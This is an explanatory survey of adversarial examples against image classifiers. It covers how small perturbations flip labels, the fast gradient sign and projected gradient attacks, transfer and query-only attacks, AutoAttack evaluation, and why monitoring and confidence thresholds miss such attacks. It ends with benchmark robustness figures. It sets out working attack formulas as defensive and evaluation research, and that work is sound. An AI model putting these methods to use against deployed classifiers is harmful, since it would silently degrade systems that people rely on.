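# Adversarial examples that go unnoticed: how much accuracy classifiers lose, and how output monitoring can reveal it

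## What is an adversarial example, and why does it set off no alarm?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a classifier give a wrong answer. A classifier is a program, often a neural network, that assigns each input a label from a fixed list, such as "panda" for a photograph, "spam" for an email or "malware" for a file. Researchers showed as early as 2004 that such inputs could fool spam filters. Research grew quickly after 2013, when two groups independently showed how to construct adversarial examples for neural networks.

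The attack is hard for whoever runs the classifier to notice because the program keeps running normally. It receives a valid input and returns a valid but wrong label, often with high confidence.

### What a classifier computes

To a classifier, an image is a long list of numbers giving the amount of red, green and blue at each pixel. The network turns that list into one score per label. Scores can be any size, positive or negative, so a last step called the softmax converts them into probabilities. With $k$ labels and scores $z_1, \ldots, z_k$, the probability of label $i$ is

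$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{z_1} + e^{z_2} + \cdots + e^{z_k}}$$

Suppose there are three labels, and a photograph scores 4 for panda, 2 for gibbon and 1 for bus. The softmax converts these scores to probabilities of 84%, 11% and 4%. The classifier outputs the label with the largest probability, here panda, and that probability is its confidence.

The probabilities always add up to one, so unless the builders include a label for "none of these", one of the listed labels must get the highest probability. The exponentials also magnify differences between scores. If the gibbon score rose from 2 to 9 and the other two stayed the same, the output would be gibbon at 99.3%. Confidence therefore reflects how far one score exceeds the others. It need not match how often the classifier is right, and training doesn't guarantee that it will on inputs unlike the training data.

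### How small is a small change?

Experimenters limit an attack with a perturbation budget, ε, which is the largest change the attack may make to the input under a stated measure of size. Two measures are common. $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel value. $L_2$, the Euclidean distance, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values.

The most common budget is 8/255 under the first measure. An ordinary digital image stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Programs usually rescale this range to 0–1, so one step is 1/255 and eight steps are about 0.031. With this budget, a red value of 120 can change to anything from 112 to 128. Every other value can also change by up to 8 at the same time, and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values.

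Converting between the two measures requires the image size. Shifting every value by 8/255 gives a Euclidean distance of 12.2 in that image but only 1.7 in one of 32 by 32 pixels, so an ε is hard to interpret unless its measure is stated.

### Ostriches and a gibbon

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest Euclidean change to a photograph that would make a classifier give it a wrong label of their choosing. For every sample they tried, they found an altered version that was very close to the original and hard to tell apart from it by eye. This contradicted the common assumption they had started from, that a good classifier gives the same label to images that look the same. In one demonstration, AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled a whole set of altered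 photographs "ostrich".

For comparison, they added so much random noise to handwritten digits that a person could hardly read them, and about half still received the right label. Deliberate changes roughly a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero on the networks the changes were designed for. The harm a change does therefore depends far more on its direction than on its size.

The best-known example came a year later. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) took a photograph that GoogLeNet, another image classifier, labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They added a faint pattern with ε = 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, after GoogLeNet converts the image to its own number range. The picture still looks like the same panda, but GoogLeNet labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. It labelled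 the pattern alone "nematode" with 8.2% confidence.

The network was much more confident in the wrong answer than it had been in the right one. Goodfellow and colleagues also found high confidence in wrong answers on a standard set of handwritten digits, where they made a network mislabel 89.4% of the altered images with an average confidence of 97.6%. The budget was much larger, at 0.25, but people can still read digits altered that much. A simpler classifier mislabeled 99.9% of the images in the same test with a lower average confidence, 79.3%, so the level of false confidence varies between models. Training a network on adversarial examples cut its error rate to 17.9%, but its average confidence in the remaining errors was still 81.4%.

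### What the attacker controls and knows

Adversarial examples are attacks on a finished model. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls them evasion attacks and separates them from poisoning. In poisoning, the attacker interferes with training, for example by inserting bad data, so that the model learns the wrong thing. An audit might find the resulting fault in the model or its data, but an evasion attack changes neither, so inspecting the model file or the training set won't reveal it.

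Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the model's architecture, parameters and training data. A black-box attacker can only send queries and read the replies, which may be labels alone or labels with confidences. Some attackers have partial knowledge. White-box access is a strong assumption, and researchers use it mainly to learn how a system performs in the worst case. Adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence in place, serve the same purpose. Keeping the model secret gives only limited protection, however, because recent black-box attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to Vassilev and colleagues.

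### The alarms that stay quiet

Operators of online systems monitor whether servers respond, how quickly they respond and how many requests end in an error. None of these measures changes when a classifier returns a wrong label. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) observes that machine learning systems "tend to fail silently" on unexpected inputs, whereas well-designed software would ideally send out warnings. The textbook chapter *Robust AI* gives the example of a car's perception system that labels a truck as sky without crashing.

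The same gap exists in newer infrastructure. *FailureAtlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) studies gateways, the software that passes requests from applications to language models. One bug deleted turns from users' conversations while every request returned HTTP 200, the web's code for success. Latency, error rate and server health all looked normal, and Pandey and Singh noticed the bug only because a separate measure of answer quality had dropped. Their catalogue has just five entries, none of them an attack, but the same reasoning applies to adversarial examples, because a health check passes whether the classifier answers "panda" or "gibbon".

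Many systems act on predictions above a confidence threshold and send the rest to a person, but this check can miss an adversarial example. In the panda case, a 60% threshold would send the untouched photograph to a reviewer, because the classifier labelled it correctly with only 57.7% confidence. The altered photograph would pass without review, because the classifier gave it the wrong label with 99.3% confidence.

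*Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification* (2023) uses the term "silent failure" only when a classifier is wrong and the score meant to flag its doubtful predictions misses the error. The failures it describes have natural causes, such as a new scanner or an unfamiliar form of a disease, but attackers can also cause such failures deliberately.

A commercial phishing detector described by Vassilev and colleagues passed web pages to security analysts when it was uncertain about them. Among 4,600 of these pages, researchers identified 100 adversarial examples, most of them made crudely by cropping, masking or blurring. Attacks that the detector confidently labelled harmless were not in this sample, so we cannot tell from these data how many there were.

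Whether people notice an adversarial change depends on its size, so the word "imperceptible" is not always accurate. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) showed 330 people bird photographs, some unaltered and some altered at budgets from 1/255 to 8/255, and asked whether each had been tampered with. People almost always missed the smallest changes. They caught most changes from 4/255 upwards, and their success rate passed 80% at 8/255.

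In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), by contrast, viewers picked out only 27.4% of altered images at a budget of 8 and 42% at 16, even though they knew some images were altered. For *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026), six election-security experts reviewed physical adversarial examples and judged by majority vote that a level of 16/255 was imperceptible to them.

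These results don't conflict, because ε doesn't measure visibility. How much a person sees also depends on the picture, the attack's pattern and what the viewer has just been shown; Redgrave and Czajka's participants saw a heavily altered image beside a clean one before they began. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) reports that changes at 8/255 averaged 0.067 on a standard measure of perceptual difference, compared with 0.074 for trimming two pixels from an image and resizing it, and 0.006 for a high-quality JPEG re-save. On close inspection, the attack was visible in a minority of images. An 8/255 attack is thus about as conspicuous as a minor edit of the kind ordinary uploads routinely go through.

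Attackers can often stay well below that level. At 1/255, where Redgrave and Czajka's viewers could barely detect the changes, the accuracy of an ordinarily trained network on the same kind of bird photographs fell from 73.7% to 0.15%. All of these viewers had also been asked to look for tampering. In a deployed system, there is usually no untouched original to compare with, and people rarely look at the images because the classifier is there to spare them that work.

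### Why live accuracy is unknown

The damage would show up in the classifier's accuracy, the share of inputs it labels correctly. Accuracy is easy to measure in a laboratory, because the experimenter has the true label of every test input. Clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered test inputs, and robust accuracy is accuracy on the same inputs after an attacker alters each one within the budget.

Live traffic arrives without true labels. A bank may wait months to learn whether a borrower defaults. If a filter lets a forbidden image through, no one may ever report it. Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) reviewed 136 studies and articles in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* and noted that true labels are often unavailable at runtime. As proxies for accuracy, teams watch for distribution shift, a change over time in the kind of inputs that reach the classifier, and for changes in the mix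 of labels it outputs. These proxies can change when accuracy hasn't, and they can also barely change when accuracy falls.

Rerunning the original test does not reveal attacks, because the model and the test images have not changed. Clean accuracy will be the same as it was before launch, however many attacks succeed.

Some evidence exists on how long silent failures last, but none of it concerns attacks. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) classes 19 of 36 publicly documented AI incidents as silent. The median time to detection was 72 hours across all 36 incidents, and 720 hours (30 days) for the five in which the evaluation itself was at fault. The selection favours incidents with documented harm, so these figures can't serve as rates for AI systems in general. They do make it plausible that a failure can go unnoticed for weeks when the evaluation that should reveal it is at fault.

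### Scoring an alarm

If existing alarms miss an attack, the obvious response is to build a detector, a test that marks a single input as suspicious. Most detectors give each input a suspicion score, and the operator chooses how high the score must be to trigger an alert. The invented counts below show how a detector might score 100 attacks and 1,000 ordinary inputs.

| Suspicion score | Attacks | Ordinary inputs |
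|---|---:|---:|
| High | 60 | 10 |
| Medium | 30 | 90 |
| Low | 10 | 900 |
| Total | 100 | 1,000 |

The true-positive rate is the share of attacks that raise an alert, and the false-positive rate is the share of ordinary inputs that do. If only high scores trigger an alert, the detector catches 60 of 100 attacks and wrongly flags 10 of 1,000 ordinary inputs, so its true-positive rate is 60% and its false-positive rate is 1%. If medium scores also trigger an alert, the same detector's rates become 90% and 10%. A true-positive rate is almost uninformative without the false-positive rate, because both depend on which scores the operator chooses to trigger an alert.

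Researchers often summarize a detector's performance across all alert levels with one number, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the alert level moves from strict to lax. The AUROC equals the chance that a randomly drawn attack has a higher suspicion score than a randomly drawn ordinary input, with ties counting half. It is 0.5 for random guessing, 1 for perfect separation, and 0.93 for the detector in the table.

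The AUROC of 0.93 can mislead, because about nine tenths of it comes from the part of the curve where the false-positive rate exceeds 10%, which few operators could tolerate. A detector can have a high AUROC and still miss most attacks at a false-positive rate its owner would accept. The table also contains one attack for every ten ordinary inputs. In live traffic the attack share, written q, may be far smaller, and then even a 1% false-positive rate can produce far more false alerts than real ones.

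## How can a tiny change reverse a classifier's answer?

How an attack works determines what a detector can look for. A classifier combines thousands of input values, so an attacker who changes each one slightly in the right direction can change the result a lot. Ordinary arithmetic can show this for the simplest kind of classifier.

### A linear classifier in numbers

A linear classifier multiplies each input value by a fixed number, its weight, and adds up the products. With inputs $x_1, \ldots, x_n$, weights $w_1, \ldots, w_n$ and a constant $b$, the score is

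$$s = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \cdots + w_nx_n + b$$

A positive score $s$ means "cat" and a negative one means "dog". With only two labels, the softmax simplifies to $1/(1+e^{-s})$, which is the confidence in "cat".

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. Suppose every weight is either +0.05 or −0.05, and an unaltered photograph of a cat scores +2, which gives 88% confidence in the right label. An attacker who can change each value by up to 8/255 lowers every value with a positive weight by that amount and raises every value with a negative weight by the same amount. Each change lowers the score by only about 0.0016, but together the 3,072 changes lower it by about 4.8, to about −2.8. The classifier then labels the image "dog" with 94% confidence.

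In general, the largest possible shift is $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight and $n$ is the number of inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that the budget caps ε but not $n$, so many invisible changes can add up to one large change in the output. (A pixel that is already fully black or white can move only one way, so the shift in a real image is somewhat smaller.)

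Now suppose each value goes up or down by 8/255 at random. About half the changes raise the score and half lower it, so they nearly cancel. The typical shift is $0.05 \times 8/255 \times \sqrt{3072}$, or about 0.09. Reversing the answer would take a shift 23 times larger, which practically never happens by chance.

The deliberate change is $\sqrt{n}$ times as effective as the random one, whatever size the weights share. The factor is 55 for this small image and 388 for a 224-by-224-pixel image. In *A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability*, Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin describe an earlier proof that the gap between random and worst-case changes also grows in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$ for a wider family of simple classifiers.

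Real linear classifiers behave much like the invented one. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and it misclassified 1.6% of clean digits. The same kind of attack, with a budget of 0.25, raised its error rate to 99%.

### The fast gradient sign method

In a deep network, no pixel has a fixed weight, because its influence on the output depends on the rest of the image. The gradient takes the place of the weights. For each input value, it gives the rate at which the network's loss would rise if that value increased slightly. The loss is the measure of error that training tries to reduce, so an attacker wants to raise it. The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, does this in one step:

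$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $y$ its true label, $\theta$ the network's parameters and $J$ the loss. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image is $\nabla_x J$, and "sign" keeps only its direction, up or down, for each pixel. Every pixel value then moves by the full budget in whichever direction increases the loss. For the two-label linear classifier, this is the attack worked out above.

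The method also works on deep networks because a smooth function responds almost linearly to a small enough change. Goodfellow and colleagues added that engineers deliberately choose nearly linear network components because these are easier to train. The gradient also takes little computation, since it comes from backpropagation, the procedure that training already uses.

### Repeated steps and shortest routes

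One large step can overshoot, because the gradient at the original image may be a poor guide further away. Projected gradient descent takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

The step size is $\alpha$, and $\Pi$ is the projection, which moves any value outside the budget back to its edge. If a red value started at 120 and the steps have taken it to 130, the projection sets it to 128. Testers often run the procedure from several random starting points within the budget and keep the most damaging result.

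Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, tested how much the starting point matters by running the search from 100,000 random starts around each of several images. The searches ended at many different altered images, but with very similar losses. The researchers conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better, so a network that withstood this one would withstand them all. Later tests showed that this attack can fail badly on some networks.

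A minimum-distance attack looks for the smallest change that alters the label, as Szegedy and colleagues did when they first described adversarial examples. For a linear classifier, a formula gives the size of this change. The cat photograph scores +2, and moving every value by $\varepsilon$ shifts the score by $153.6\,\varepsilon$, so the score reaches zero at $\varepsilon = 0.013$, or 3.3 steps out of 255. For a deep network, the attack uses the gradient to estimate where the nearest boundary between labels lies, moves there and estimates again. The distances it finds for a set of test images give an estimate of robust accuracy at every budget at once, because an image withstands any budget smaller than its distance.

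### Attacks without access to the model

All of these methods need the model's gradient. An attacker who lacks it can use a transfer attack, which means building or obtaining a different model for the same task, attacking that one and reusing the altered images. This works because models that learn the same task from similar data often respond to similar patterns. Suppose a second linear classifier also gives the cat photograph a score of +2 and has weights of the same size as the first, but a fifth of them have the opposite sign. The change designed for the first classifier then lowers the second one's score by 2.9 instead of 4.8, which is still enough to change its answer from "cat" to "dog".

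Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a group of twelve networks that classified handwritten digits by averaging their outputs. An attack on the whole group at a budget of 0.25 produced a 91.1% error rate, and an attack designed for just one member still produced 87.9%. Adding more models of the same kind therefore gave little protection. Attacks transfer somewhat less well between models that differ more, and the networks that Mądry and colleagues trained on adversarial examples withstood transferred attacks better than direct ones.

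A query-only attack needs no second model. If the replies include confidences, the attacker can estimate the gradient one input value at a time by changing each value slightly and measuring how the confidence changes. This takes about 3,000 queries per gradient even for a tiny image. Random search avoids estimating the gradient. It tries a random change within the budget and keeps it only if confidence in the correct label falls. The helpful changes therefore accumulate, whereas the effects of plain noise cancel out. The search also sends the operator a long run of nearly identical images.

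### AutoAttack and the trouble with weak tests

When an attack fails on an image, a better one might still succeed. Any measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit on the true figure, and a weak attack makes a network look safer than it is.

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) gives two reasons why projected gradient descent can be a weak attack. Its fixed step size doesn't suit every network, and the usual loss can make the computed gradient vanish. For example, multiplying all of a network's scores by 100 leaves every image's label unchanged. But in the earlier panda example, the scores 4, 2 and 1 become 400, 200 and 100, and the probability of "gibbon" drops to about $10^{-87}$, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The computed gradient is then also zero, so the attack has no direction to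 follow, even though the network is no harder to fool than before.

To fix this, Croce and Hein divided the lead of the right label by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores:

$$-\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

This gives −2/3 both for scores of 4, 2 and 1 and for scores of 400, 200 and 100. They also made the attack set its step size automatically, halving it whenever progress stalls.

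The AutoAttack test suite runs four attacks with fixed settings. Two are improved versions of projected gradient descent, one using the usual loss and the other a variant of the new ratio. The third, FAB, is a minimum-distance attack. The fourth, Square Attack, is a random search that relies only on querying the network, up to 5,000 times per image. An image counts as correctly classified only if the network labels it correctly under all four attacks.

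The table shows the percentage of all test images that each of three defended classifiers of small photographs still labelled correctly at a budget of about 8/255.

| Test | Classifier A | Classifier B | Classifier C |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No attack | 81.3 | 79.3 | 93.5 |
| Gradient steps, usual loss | 79.7 | 40.0 | 89.5 |
| Gradient steps, ratio loss | 41.2 | 32.3 | 0.0 |
| Minimum distance (FAB) | 40.7 | 79.3 | 0.0 |
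| Query-only (Square Attack) | 48.0 | 20.4 | 35.8 |
| All four combined | 40.2 | 18.5 | 0.0 |
| Figure in the original paper | 43.2 | 52.4 | 31.4 |

Two of the later attacks reduced classifier C's accuracy to zero, but a tester who used only the first attack would have thought it almost invulnerable. For classifier B, the minimum-distance attack did not lower accuracy at all, while the query-only search lowered it the most. This suggests that the defence had made the gradient misleading without removing the weakness.

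Croce and Hein retested 49 defended classifiers with AutoAttack. Robust accuracy was lower than the original paper reported for 48 of them, and for 13 the difference exceeded ten percentage points. AutoAttack has since become a common test. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), the public leaderboard RobustBench used it to score more than 120 defended models. But Croce and Hein recommended it only as a minimum test, and an attack designed for a particular defence may still find more adversarial examples.

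### Why large random noise finds so little

Many engineers test a classifier by adding random noise to its inputs and checking that the labels stay the same. The linear example suggests that this test will miss adversarial weaknesses. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024) measured how badly it misses them in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*.

For three sets of images, researchers trained a separate network to distinguish each pair of classes, such as aeroplanes from cats. They then moved each correctly classified image along its gradient until the network's label changed, and recorded the Euclidean size of the smallest change needed. On the CIFAR-10 test photographs, the average size ranged from 0.35 to 1.47, depending on the pair. All of these averages are below the 1.7 that a budget of 8/255 allows in an image of this size.

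Sutton and colleagues then applied 2,000 random perturbations to each image on which the attack had succeeded, with noise up to two, five or ten times as large as the successful attack on that image. They counted an image as vulnerable to noise if even one of the 2,000 changed its label. They also tested two ready-made networks for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, with noise at ten times the attack size.

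| Test images | Fooled by the attack | Fooled by noise, 2× | Noise, 5× | Noise, 10× |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 90.0% | 0.17% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing | 53.0% | 0.09% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| German traffic signs | 77.0% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 network | 94.2% | – | – | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 network | 97.1% | – | – | 1.4% |

The first three rows are medians over pairs of classes, and the noise columns give shares of the images that the attack had fooled. Even the 40.6% overstates what an ordinary noise test would catch, because it counts an image if any of 2,000 noise samples changed its label. For one cat photograph, noise at ten times the attack size changed some pixel values by more than the whole range from black to white, yet only 83 of the 2,000 samples (4.15%) changed the label. For an aeroplane photograph, only four samples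 changed it.

A theorem in the same paper explains the gap. Suppose the boundary between two labels is flat and lies at distance $\epsilon$ from an image with $n$ values, and a tester draws noise evenly from a ball of radius $\delta$ around the image. The chance that one draw crosses the boundary is at most

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{\epsilon^2}{\delta^2}\right)^{n/2}$$

For a CIFAR-10 image and noise ten times the distance to the boundary, the chance that a random draw crosses a flat boundary is about one in ten million. The networks failed far more often. One likely reason is that Sutton and colleagues searched for attacks along a single direction, so the true distance to the boundary may be shorter than they recorded. If it were half as long, a few draws in every thousand would cross a flat boundary. Real boundaries also curve. The theorem therefore explains why noise is so inefficient,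 but it doesn't predict the failure rates.

The paper also shows that, in a simplified model where the two classes touch, noise keeps revealing errors however many inputs there are. Once a fixed gap separates the classes, the chance that noise reveals an error shrinks exponentially with the number of inputs, but a small deliberate change can still fool the classifier on most images. A clear margin between classes can therefore let a classifier pass a noise test even though it is easy to attack.

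Training on noisy images doesn't solve the problem either. In the 2023 preprint of the study, Sutton and colleagues reported results for nine pairs of CIFAR-10 classes after training with noise of up to the full pixel range. Accuracy on clean test images fell by 5 to 21 percentage points. The share of correctly classified images that an attack could fool rose for five pairs and fell for four. Goodfellow and colleagues had found similar results with handwritten digits, where error rates under attack were 86% to 90% after training with random noise, compared with 17.9% after training on adversarial examples.

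### Why do trained networks have this weakness?

Researchers still disagree about the cause. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed it to networks' near-linearity, and *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) still cites their account. The best support for this account is that an attack derived from linear arithmetic works on deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues also tested a strongly non-linear network, whose response fades as an input moves away from a learned pattern. It mislabelled 55.4% of the altered digits, but its average confidence in those errors was only 1.2%. However, such networks generalise poorly.

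*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linear account directly. Many networks divide their inputs into regions and are exactly linear within each one, and the linear account assumes that an image and its adversarial version lie in the same region. The paper found that they lie in different regions, and that the path between them crosses more regions than a path in a random direction. This rules out the strict version of the account. A looser version is still possible, in which the slope changes between regions but stays similar enough for the effects of small pixel changes to add up.

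Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, argued that linearity does not sufficiently explain adversarial examples. In their account, the boundary between labels leans towards the data along directions in which the training images hardly vary. Ordinary test images hardly vary in those directions either, so the tilt reduces accuracy only slightly and testers don't notice it. A related idea is that networks behave well on realistic images and erratically just outside that set, where they had no training examples. This can't be the full explanation, because researchers have also found adversarial examples within the set of realistic images, as *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) notes.

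Another explanation, summarised in *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (2026), is that ordinary training rewards any pattern that predicts the label, including patterns that a tiny change can reverse. People don't use such patterns, so they see no difference when an attacker reverses them. This fits the classifier for 3s and 7s, whose pattern of weights separated the digits with 98.4% accuracy but looked unrelated to either digit to a person. It also fits transfer, since different models can learn the same useful but fragile pattern from similar data.

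In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) proposed that adversarial examples can arise from the way a network represents concepts. A network often represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the representations overlap, and changing one also changes others. In artificial tasks where they could control the overlap, overlap alone was enough to create adversarial examples. They present this as an addition to the older explanations.

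The geometric explanation is that in high dimensions almost every point lies near a boundary. Bastounis and colleagues illustrate this with points spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1, where the label depends on which side of the equator a point lies. In three dimensions, many points are far from the equator. In 3,072 dimensions, at least 98% lie within 0.14 of it, so a short move can change the label of nearly every point, even if the classifier makes no mistakes. The argument's strength is that it doesn't depend on how the classifier works, but it does assume that the data are spread evenly over a sphere, and photographs are not.

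These explanations can all be partly right. Geometry can put images close to a boundary, training can teach the network many fragile patterns, and near-linear behaviour makes it easy to find a small change that crosses the boundary. None of them proves that every accurate classifier must be fragile. Bastounis and colleagues describe data for which some networks of a given design are both accurate and stable, while others with almost identical parameters are just as accurate but easy to fool, so testing accuracy on clean images cannot distinguish them.

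## How much accuracy do classifiers lose under test attacks?

Image classifiers with ordinary training lose almost all their accuracy under strong attacks. The best networks built to resist attacks lose about 13 to 21 percentage points on the two most common benchmarks and more than 30 on a third.

Most of the comparable figures come from the RobustBench leaderboard, which runs AutoAttack on all 10,000 test photographs of CIFAR-10 and 5,000 from ImageNet. *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, limits entries to networks that have generally nonzero gradients, always give the same output for the same input, and run no optimisation while classifying. Defences that break these rules often make gradient-based attacks harder without removing the network's vulnerability. When someone finds a stronger attack on a listed network, the maintainers record the lower score next to the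 AutoAttack score.

### Networks with ordinary training

An ordinarily trained WideResNet-28-10, a common image network, correctly labels 94.78% of the unaltered photographs in CIFAR-10, which has ten labels such as "cat" and "aeroplane". Under attack at a budget of 8/255, its accuracy falls to 0.0%, according to RobustBench. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 labels, an ordinary ResNet-50 falls from 76.52% to 0.00% at half that budget, according to Croce and colleagues. The attack succeeded on all of the roughly 3,800 test images that ResNet-50 had labelled correctly.

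Random guessing would classify 10% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. An attacked network can do worse because the attacker knows each photograph's correct label and alters the photograph to push the network away from that label.

In Redgrave and Czajka's tests with bird photographs, an attack budget of 1/255 was enough to cut an ordinary network's accuracy to 0.15%, so even 4/255 is more than an attacker needs. Once accuracy reaches zero, a larger budget can't lower it, so the usual benchmark budgets don't distinguish a fragile network from an extremely fragile one.

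### Adversarial training

The most widely studied defence is adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked images instead of clean ones, or alongside them. Goodfellow and colleagues introduced it with their one-step attack, and Mądry and colleagues strengthened it with projected gradient descent. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, write the goal as

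$$\min_\theta \sum_{(x_i, y_i)\in D} \; \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x_i + \delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $D$ is the training set, $f_\theta$ is the network with parameters $\theta$, $L$ is the loss, and $\delta_i$ is the change to image $x_i$. The attacker chooses each $\delta_i$ within the budget to maximize the loss (the inner maximum), and the trainer chooses $\theta$ to minimize the resulting loss (the outer minimum).

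For each small batch of images, the training program attacks every image using the current network, then adjusts the network's parameters so that it labels the attacked images correctly. The attacks have to be new each time because a network could learn to resist a fixed set of adversarial examples and still fail on others.

Every attack step needs its own pass through the network, so the method is slow. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that building a robust network takes 3 to 30 times as long as building an ordinary one.

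The linear cat-and-dog classifier from the previous section shows what this training can change. It had 3,072 weights of +0.05 or −0.05 and gave a photograph of a cat a score of +2, which an attack at 8/255 lowered by 4.8. Suppose 300 of the weights respond to large, clear features and together contribute 1.5 to the score, while the other 2,772 respond to faint textures and together contribute 0.5. The attack can lower the contribution from textures by 4.3, but the contribution from clear features by only 0.5.

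If training sets the 2,772 texture weights to zero, the cat scores 1.5 without an attack and 1.0 under the worst possible one, so the classifier still labels it a cat. But confidence in the unaltered photograph drops from 88% to 82%, and a cat that the classifier recognised mainly by its texture may now be labelled a dog. Adversarial training can therefore reduce accuracy on unaltered images, because it discourages the network from using patterns that are useful but easy to reverse.

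### The best results so far

The network that Mądry and colleagues trained scores 87.14% on clean CIFAR-10 photographs and 44.04% under AutoAttack at 8/255. The best robust accuracy on RobustBench rose to 59.53% with a network from 2019, 65.87% with one from 2020 and 71.07% with one from 2023. In April 2026, the leader was a network that Bartoldson and colleagues published in 2024, which scored 93.68% on clean photographs and 73.71% under attack. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still lists it first.

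A later network scores higher. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports 95.76% clean accuracy and 74.97% under AutoAttack at the same budget. The network is a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and learns how they relate to each other. It was not on the leaderboard in April 2026.

A lead of 1.3 points under AutoAttack can disappear under a different attack. The second network on the leaderboard, which adds a processing step called MeanSparse to Bartoldson's, first scored 75.28%. An attack designed around that step lowered its score to 73.10%, below that of Bartoldson's network alone. Another entry, from 2021, fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when testers also used adversarial examples made for a different network. Other attacks could also lower Wu and colleagues' figure, so it should be read as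 an upper limit.

Much of the progress came from more training images. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000, so researchers use image generators to make more. Bartoldson and colleagues used 300 million generated images. Wu and colleagues trained the same network on different mixtures of real and generated images, then attacked it with 40 steps of projected gradient descent. With only real training images, it reached 77.16% accuracy on unaltered images and 56.85% under attack. When nine tenths of the training images were generated, it reached 94.40% and 73.77%.

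Larger models and longer training also help, but less. Trained with generated images, Wu and colleagues' smaller transformer scored 71.31% under AutoAttack after 2,000 passes through the training data and 72.52% after 6,000. The larger one reached 74.97% after 10,000 passes.

Classifiers lose more accuracy on CIFAR-100, which has 100 labels instead of ten. The leading CIFAR-100 network on RobustBench falls from 75.22% to 42.66% at 8/255. Wu and colleagues reported a fall from 82.45% to 44.07%. One likely reason for the larger losses is that CIFAR-100 has only 500 training photographs per label. Many of its labels also name things that look alike, such as different kinds of trees, so there are probably more wrong labels that a small change could produce.

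ImageNet comparisons normally use the smaller budget of 4/255. The best entry that Croce and colleagues list is a Swin-L, a large transformer, whose accuracy falls from 78.62% to 59.68%. In 2024, Wang and colleagues reported a network, not in that list, with 83.9% accuracy on clean images and 71.0% under AutoAttack. It has about a billion parameters, and its training set included more than a billion images from the web. To save computation, they trained mostly on small images with two-step attacks, then briefly on larger images with three-step attacks, but training still took about 12 times as much computation as for the previous best network.

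Web images rarely come with a label from a fixed list, but they often come with a caption. Wang and colleagues therefore trained their network to match each attacked image to its caption, which the text half of CLIP, a vision-language model, turns into numbers. CLIP can do the same with label names such as "goldfish", and an image then gets the label whose text fits it best. Their result shows that adversarial training also works for classifiers built like vision-language models. It is only weak evidence about ordinary vision-language models, which have had no such training.

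### Four robust ImageNet classifiers

*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) compared four networks, all adversarially trained at 4/255. The figures are percentages of the same 1,000 ImageNet photographs.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Clean | 100 gradient steps | AutoAttack | Points lost to AutoAttack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
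| ResNet-101 | 44.5 | 71.0 | 46.5 | 42.2 | 28.8 |
| ViT-B/16 | 86.6 | 74.7 | 52.2 | 49.7 | 25.0 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 197.8 | 78.8 | 61.7 | 60.1 | 18.7 |
| Swin-L | 196.5 | 79.7 | 63.9 | 62.3 | 17.4 |

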